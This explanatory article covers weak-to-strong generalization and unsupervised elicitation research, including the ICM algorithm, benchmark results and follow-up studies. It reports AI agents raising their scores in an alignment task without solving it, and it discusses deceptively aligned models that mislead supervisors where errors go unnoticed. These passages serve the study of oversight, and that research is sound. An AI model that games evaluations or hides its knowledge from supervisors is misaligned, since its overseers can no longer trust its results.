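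A probing experiment suggests that training on weak labels can also increase salience. Probes trained with correct labels averaged 72 percent accuracy on the original model's activations and 78 percent after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the full model on correct labels reached 82 percent. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, so a method like CCS might work better after such training.

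Many other ideas failed, including stronger regularization, averaging the model's weights over training, and penalizing students for answering differently when a question was reworded.

### When copying the supervisor is easy

Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although training rewarded them for agreeing. This gave Burns reason to worry that some of the success on language tasks came from the students' difficulty imitating their supervisors, a difficulty that superhuman models will not have.

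The team tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match its training labels by repeating that answer. Compared with the original tasks, average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on a few datasets, but no longer in general.

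A real student model would not be given its supervisor's answer in the prompt. But a superhuman model trained on human writing might predict a person's judgement almost as easily as it could read it there, and this result is the best available evidence of what could happen in that case.

Supervisors with the same accuracy can also affect students very differently. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the team made several sets of labels with equal error rates but different patterns of error. When the errors were random, students could often ignore them and learn the underlying task. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students quickly learned the pattern. Human mistakes are often systematic, so a supervisor's error rate alone is a poor predictor of how well a student will do. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing weak supervisors by what the student inherits from them.

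Another option is to train only on cases that people can judge correctly. The team tried this on chess, using correct labels for easy puzzles. The students did well on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Training on correct labels for easy puzzles was not enough to get the models' best performance on hard ones.

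### Knowledge that pretraining did not spell out

The other main gap is leakage from pretraining, since GPT-4's training data probably included human answers to questions like those in the language datasets. To avoid this, the team ran an experiment on image classification. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 model, and the students used DINO, a family of vision models trained on images without labels. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained probes on their activations with AlexNet's labels.

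| Student | AlexNet accuracy (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5 |

The students outperformed AlexNet without seeing a correct label, so the effect does not depend on having seen the answers before. This only partly settles the worry, because people can easily recognize the objects in these pictures, and the visual features that distinguish them may be much more salient than whatever a superhuman model knows about the safety of its own code.

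### The plan behind the experiments

OpenAI's superalignment team did not expect to align an arbitrarily intelligent system this way. It planned to align the first model capable of automating alignment research, then have that model work out how to align its successors. An appendix to the paper lists what a plan based on weak-to-strong generalization takes for granted:

- Base models are highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so are not deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later.
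- The concepts researchers draw out can withstand optimization, or do not need to.
- Superhuman models represent the concepts people care about, such as honesty, in a form that people would endorse and can elicit.
- AI progress is gradual enough for somewhat superhuman models to help before much stronger ones arrive.
- Those moderately superhuman models are capable enough to solve the rest of the problem.
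- Researchers can avoid catastrophe without first settling philosophical questions about human values.

The assumption about deception matters most. Every student in these experiments was a base model with no apparent reason to hide what it knew. A deceptive model could answer correctly wherever its supervisor might catch an error and mislead the supervisor elsewhere. In February 2024, Burns described the goal as making a model honest. He reasoned that a model that is actively lying should know that it is, and that the task is to get it to say so. This is a reason to expect the model to have the knowledge, but training on human labels may not elicit it if the model is trying to conceal it.

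The experiments also left the assumption about optimization untested. The team measured how accurately reward models predicted preferences, but did not use those models to train an assistant. Reinforcement learning pushes an assistant toward high-scoring responses, including any the reward model overrates, so a reward model with good average accuracy can still fail when used for training. The team acknowledged that their assumptions might be false and called for work to test them.

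### Reception and later research

Press coverage was cautious. Slashdot's *OpenAI's In-House Initiative Explores Stopping an AI From Going Rogue* quoted Burns telling MIT Technology Review that success with GPT-2 and GPT-4 "might be evidence that you can use similar techniques" for people supervising superhuman models. SiliconANGLE's *David versus Goliath reimagined* (2023) called the results promising but mixed. Both articles repeated a claim that GPT-4 had done 20 to 70 percent better than GPT-2 on language tasks. This is probably a misreading of PGR, since a 70 percent improvement on 62 percent accuracy would exceed 100 percent accuracy.

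EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with open models in 2024, using a small Qwen model to supervise Llama 3 8B. Students again outperformed their supervisor. EleutherAI also tried several changes, including different loss functions and probe-based methods, but only a version of the confidence loss showed signs of helping consistently.

Theorists have since explained how a student can beat its teacher without any correct labels. Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), considered a student that can represent the correct answers but cannot fit every possible set of labels. They also assumed that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also learnable. If training minimizes squared error, it finds the learnable function closest to the weak labels.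 Geometry then guarantees that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

with all three measured as mean squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the student still differs from its labels by 0.08 after training, the student's error is at most 0.12. The student improves because it cannot reproduce some of the supervisor's mistakes. If it can reproduce them all, the disagreement is zero and so is the guaranteed gain, much as happened when the team put the supervisor's answer in the prompt.

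Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan offered a different explanation in 2024. If a student tends to give similar examples the same answer, and most examples similar to a mislabeled one have correct labels, the student will tend to correct the mistake. In 2025, Marko Medvedev and colleagues showed that even very simple networks with random, fixed features can outperform their teachers, provided training stops early enough. Weak-to-strong generalization can therefore occur in students with nothing like GPT-4's understanding, and is not by itself evidence that a student has learned what its supervisor intended.

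Several newer methods try to identify which weak labels are reliable enough to train on. The OpenAI team had tried keeping only the 5 to 20 percent of labels the supervisor was most confident in, but this stopped helping once the labels were about 70 to 80 percent accurate. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead give each label a trust score and discard those with low scores. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, their students matched models trained on correct labels and sometimes surpassed them. Izmailov had said that a PGR above 1 should arise only from noise. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found another cause, which was that some of the supposedly correct labels were not the best answers and their filter often recovered better ones. *DC-W2S* (2026) also selects reliable weak labels, using them to train models that grade individual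 steps of reasoning in biology.

Another approach, which Burns regarded as complementary to his own work, is to improve the supervisor. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li had copies of a strong model argue about the answer to a question and gave the arguments to weak models as extra context. The weak models then produced better labels for training the strong one, and combining several weak models made the labels more reliable.

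Wenkai Yang and colleagues reported less reassuring results in *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (2024). They trained students on goals that can conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless. The students often behaved as intended on cases their supervisor understood but went wrong on cases it did not. The problem grew as the gap in ability between student and supervisor widened, though bootstrapping through an intermediate model reduced it somewhat. Yang and colleagues call this deception, but they measured where the errors occurred, not whether a student meant to mislead anyone. A human supervisor would have trouble detecting such errors whether or not they were intentional.

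In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues studied errors that models share. Strong models gained more from training on weak models' labels when the weak models' knowledge complemented their own. But different models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, which is a problem for plans in which AI systems supervise one another.

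### AI agents take up the problem

In 2026, Anthropic used weak-to-strong training to test whether AI agents could do alignment research on their own. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier work. They reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days (800 agent-hours in total) and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

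According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents shared a forum and could submit their work to a server for scoring. Such scoring requires correct labels. A search guided by these scores can find methods that work particularly well for one dataset and pair of models, even if the student never trains on a correct label. The Decoder reported in its headline that the results "vanished in production".

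The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, including some Anthropic had not anticipated. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting.

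## Fine-tuning models on labels they produce themselves: unsupervised elicitation (2025)

A student model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns's third project removes the supervisor by having a base model label its own training data and then fine-tuning the model on those labels. The labels must be better than the model's first guesses, even though nobody corrects them.

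*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) argues that pretraining has already taught models concepts such as truthfulness, mathematical correctness and helpfulness. If so, fine-tuning only has to draw out the right concept, and the model may not need labels from people, who cannot judge the hardest cases. Burns co-wrote the original version with twelve others, including Jiaxin Wen, the first author. The paper's algorithm is called internal coherence maximization (ICM).

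### How ICM chooses labels

Each example ends in a claim, such as that a certain solution to a maths problem is correct, and ICM labels the claim true or false. It searches for the set of labels D with the highest score:

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples)

P(D) is mutual predictability. To compute it, ICM hides the label yᵢ of one example xᵢ, puts all the other examples and their labels in the prompt, and records the log probability the model gives the hidden label. It does this for every example and adds up the results. I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to speed up the search.

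Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the labels so far. ICM can also pick an example that already has a label, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent ways of labeling the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
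4. Accept the new set if its score is higher than before. If the score has dropped by d, accept it anyway with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T falls as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, then fine-tune the model on the finished labels or use them as examples in a prompt.

Step 4 comes from simulated annealing, a standard search technique that accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. With the published settings, ICM accepts a drop of 5 points about 61 percent of the time on the first step and 2 percent on the thousandth.

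For step 3, suppose "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" are both labeled "true" when ICM picks "5 + 5 = 10" and proposes "true" for that as well. The two answers to 5 + 5 can't both be right, so ICM can keep 8 as true and label 10 false, or the reverse. Say the model gives the three labels probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 under the first option, and 0.9 each under the second. The logs of these probabilities add up to −5.1 and −0.3, so ICM chooses the second option, changing the label of "5 + 5 = 8" to "false" and labeling "5 + 5 = 10" "true".

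Consistency alone would allow almost any set of labels. Choosing which of two answers is true by coin toss causes no contradiction, and neither does labeling every solution false. Mutual predictability excludes random labels, because the model can't predict one from the others, but giving every example the same label trivially satisfies it. After a hundred claims labeled "true", the model will predict "true" for the next one. On tasks that compare two responses, the consistency rule prevents this, since "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule, ICM almost always gave every example the same label on one such task.

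They present mutual predictability as their answer to the finding that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss. It helps only if the model picks up truth from examples more easily than it picks up the competing features, because labels that track some other obvious property would also be mutually predictable.

### Results on benchmarks

Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 base models on four tasks. In GSM8K, the model judges whether proposed solutions to school maths problems are correct. TruthfulQA consists of questions about common misconceptions. In Alpaca, the model decides which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. In the last task, it decides which of two blog posts was written by a man. The model had 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks.

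| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Author's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 48 | 60 | 50 | about 65 |
| CCS | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 | – |
| Labels from GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| Labels from ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
| Labels from human raters | – | – | 65.5 | – |
| Correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – | 80.5 |

ICM scored within about a point of training on correct labels wherever the table reports both. Its win over human raters on Alpaca is less impressive than it sounds, because the human training labels were rather noisy. Each came from one person, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four people.

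The gender task comes closest to the problem Burns cares about, because the model is much better at it than people. Five annotators got 60 percent on a sample of the test pairs. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the researchers could score answers that the annotators couldn't judge reliably.

Wen and colleagues wrote that their results at first seemed "clearly too good to be true". They repeated the experiments with the labels deleted from the data file, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. To check whether wrong labels have little effect on training, they also tested labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. These always gave worse results. ICM's errors probably do less harm because they fit the model's existing concept of the task.

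### Training a chat assistant

In the original version of the paper, Wen and colleagues also tried ICM on data that Anthropic had used to train the released Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used ICM with the older Claude 3 Haiku to label 6,000 comparisons, then trained a reward model on them. They used that model to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 comparisons, on which they trained the final reward model. It scored 75.0 percent on RewardBench, a test for reward models, while one trained on Anthropic's human labels scored 72.2 percent.

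They then used each reward model to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. The reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the two assistants, and the one trained without human labels won 60 percent of the comparisons. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had trained for much longer and on much more data, won 92 percent against the same human-supervised assistant, so both experimental assistants were much weaker than the released model.

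A January 2026 revision replaces this experiment with one on Claude 4 Sonnet, and the results are weaker. The two assistants performed equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. With 5,000 comparisons each, ICM's reward model slightly outperformed the human-supervised one when both used Claude 3.5 Haiku, but did worse when both used the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. When the human-supervised reward model had only 512 labels, ICM's did better on both Claude models. This comparison better represents tasks where good labels are scarce.

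Wen and colleagues point out that an unsupervised method can't elicit knowledge a model doesn't have, and they expect ICM to beat human supervision once models are broadly superhuman. Human labels did better relative to ICM with Sonnet than with Haiku. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but this result doesn't support their prediction.

### What ICM cannot find

To show one limit, the team invented a person who likes poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. With only the instruction to judge which poem was better, ICM did no better than chance. Llama's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun, so the preference was not salient and no search over labels could have found it.

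The original algorithm also failed on long inputs, because every labeled example has to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The 2026 revision avoids this problem by splitting the data into parts, fine-tuning the model on all but one part, and using it to relabel the part left out.

In their summary of the work, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen and colleagues say that people still have to write the task description or a set of principles, because the method gives limited control over what the model does. The paper adds that people would need to check that the model interprets those principles as intended.

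### Simpler methods do almost as well

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter. They first put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. Across GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca, this alone recovered 53 to 93 percent of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with correct labels. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example brought the model within a point of its performance with correct labels. Examples apparently help a base model mainly by showing it what kind of task to do.

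They then had the model label some examples, removed contradictions, put the resulting labels in the prompt for the next batch, and repeated. This recovered 83 to 100 percent of the gap with prompting and 91 to 99 percent with fine-tuning. The method never computes mutual predictability, though using earlier labels to choose later ones probably increases it.

The simple methods no longer matched training on correct labels when the datasets were larger. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels raised accuracy by roughly ten more points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing and some fell to 50–55 percent. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. Their explanation is that long training on correct labels teaches the model new things, whereas a model's own labels can only draw out what it already knows.

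They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA result. ICM's consistency check for that dataset used the correct labels to decide which answers had to agree. For a question about the biggest European city that isn't a capital, the check required London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg to have the same label. Once the model recognizes one of them as wrong, it labels the others correctly without having to judge them. Deleting the labels from the training file would not have exposed this if the groupings stayed in, so the 90.9 percent probably overstates what ICM can do without supervision.

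The gender result looks weaker too. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75 percent with zero-shot prompting, ten points more than Wen and colleagues had reported, and about 78 percent with correct labels. They aren't sure why their zero-shot figure is higher, but a difference in prompt format may be part of the reason. If their figure is right, zero-shot prompting alone elicits most of the model's superhuman ability on this task.

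When they ran the published ICM code, its label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75 percent and then fell to 46 percent before it had labeled 256 examples. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers described similar problems. The amount of computation is another obstacle, because each step has to recompute the probability of every label so far. Labeling 256 examples takes at least about 33,000 passes through the model.

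A researcher who mentored this follow-up first commented enthusiastically on the forum post for *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, but later wrote there that he was "now more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". The paper's 2026 revision nonetheless calls mutual predictability the most important term.

Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to elicit superhuman knowledge from very powerful models. Wen is more optimistic about the general approach and wrote in a forum comment that such methods "definitely have the potential to scale to the superhuman regime".

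### When truth has competition

Some of the best evidence that coherence matters comes from Mahbub, Pei and Feng's *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026). They used ICM to label survey questions the way a given group, such as Republicans or people in Jordan, would answer them, then put the labels in a prompt and asked the model to predict the group's other answers. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM's labels gave 71.7 percent accuracy on one international survey dataset, and real survey answers gave 71.2 percent. Labels that were just as accurate but less coherent did about eight points worse. The method also worked on most of the newer Qwen-3 and OLMo-3 models, but it made the smallest, OLMo-3-7B, worse than zero-shot prompting on three of four datasets.

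This success is only partly good news for eliciting truth, because it fits Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many groups' beliefs are coherent. In these experiments, the prompt named the group whose opinions the researchers wanted. For ICM to elicit the truth, the prompt must likewise specify that the researchers want true answers.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgements, including some from ETHICS, the benchmark Burns helped to write. On a separate collection of everyday judgements, ICM reached at least 81 percent accuracy with all four models they tried. For three of the four, fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels. They also report that ICM cut errors on statements about human rights from 12 percent to 4. That test counts how often a model affirms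 that various groups have various rights, so labeling every statement true would give a perfect score. Mutual predictability favors this trivial solution, so the improvement may not reflect better moral judgement.

Coherence may also help expose deception. In a small experiment, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to check GPT-5's solutions. Deceptive solutions misled the small model when it graded them directly, but they scored lower than honest ones on a measure of how well solutions to related problems predict each other.

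Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets in which other features compete more strongly with truth. They tested CCS, other probes, and repeated self-labeling in prompts, a substitute for ICM that takes less compute. They did not run ICM or fine-tune any models, so the results apply to ICM only indirectly.

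In one test, the prompt for a maths problem mentioned that a professor favored one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation or tense of a solution reduced accuracy much less, presumably because a professor's opinion is more salient to the model. In another test, the prompt explicitly asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, but nearly every method, including the stand-in for ICM, produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

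The methods also struggled to detect rare events. The task was to spot malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data that was at least 99 percent safe. No method that learned from this data exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on correct labels for a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 on the larger of two models but only 0.67 on the smaller. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and mixing easy labeled examples with unsupervised training. Both approaches helped in some cases, but not reliably.

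Their last dataset mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but none of the unsupervised methods managed this. According to their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the stand-in for ICM labeled all the politically liberal answers as correct.
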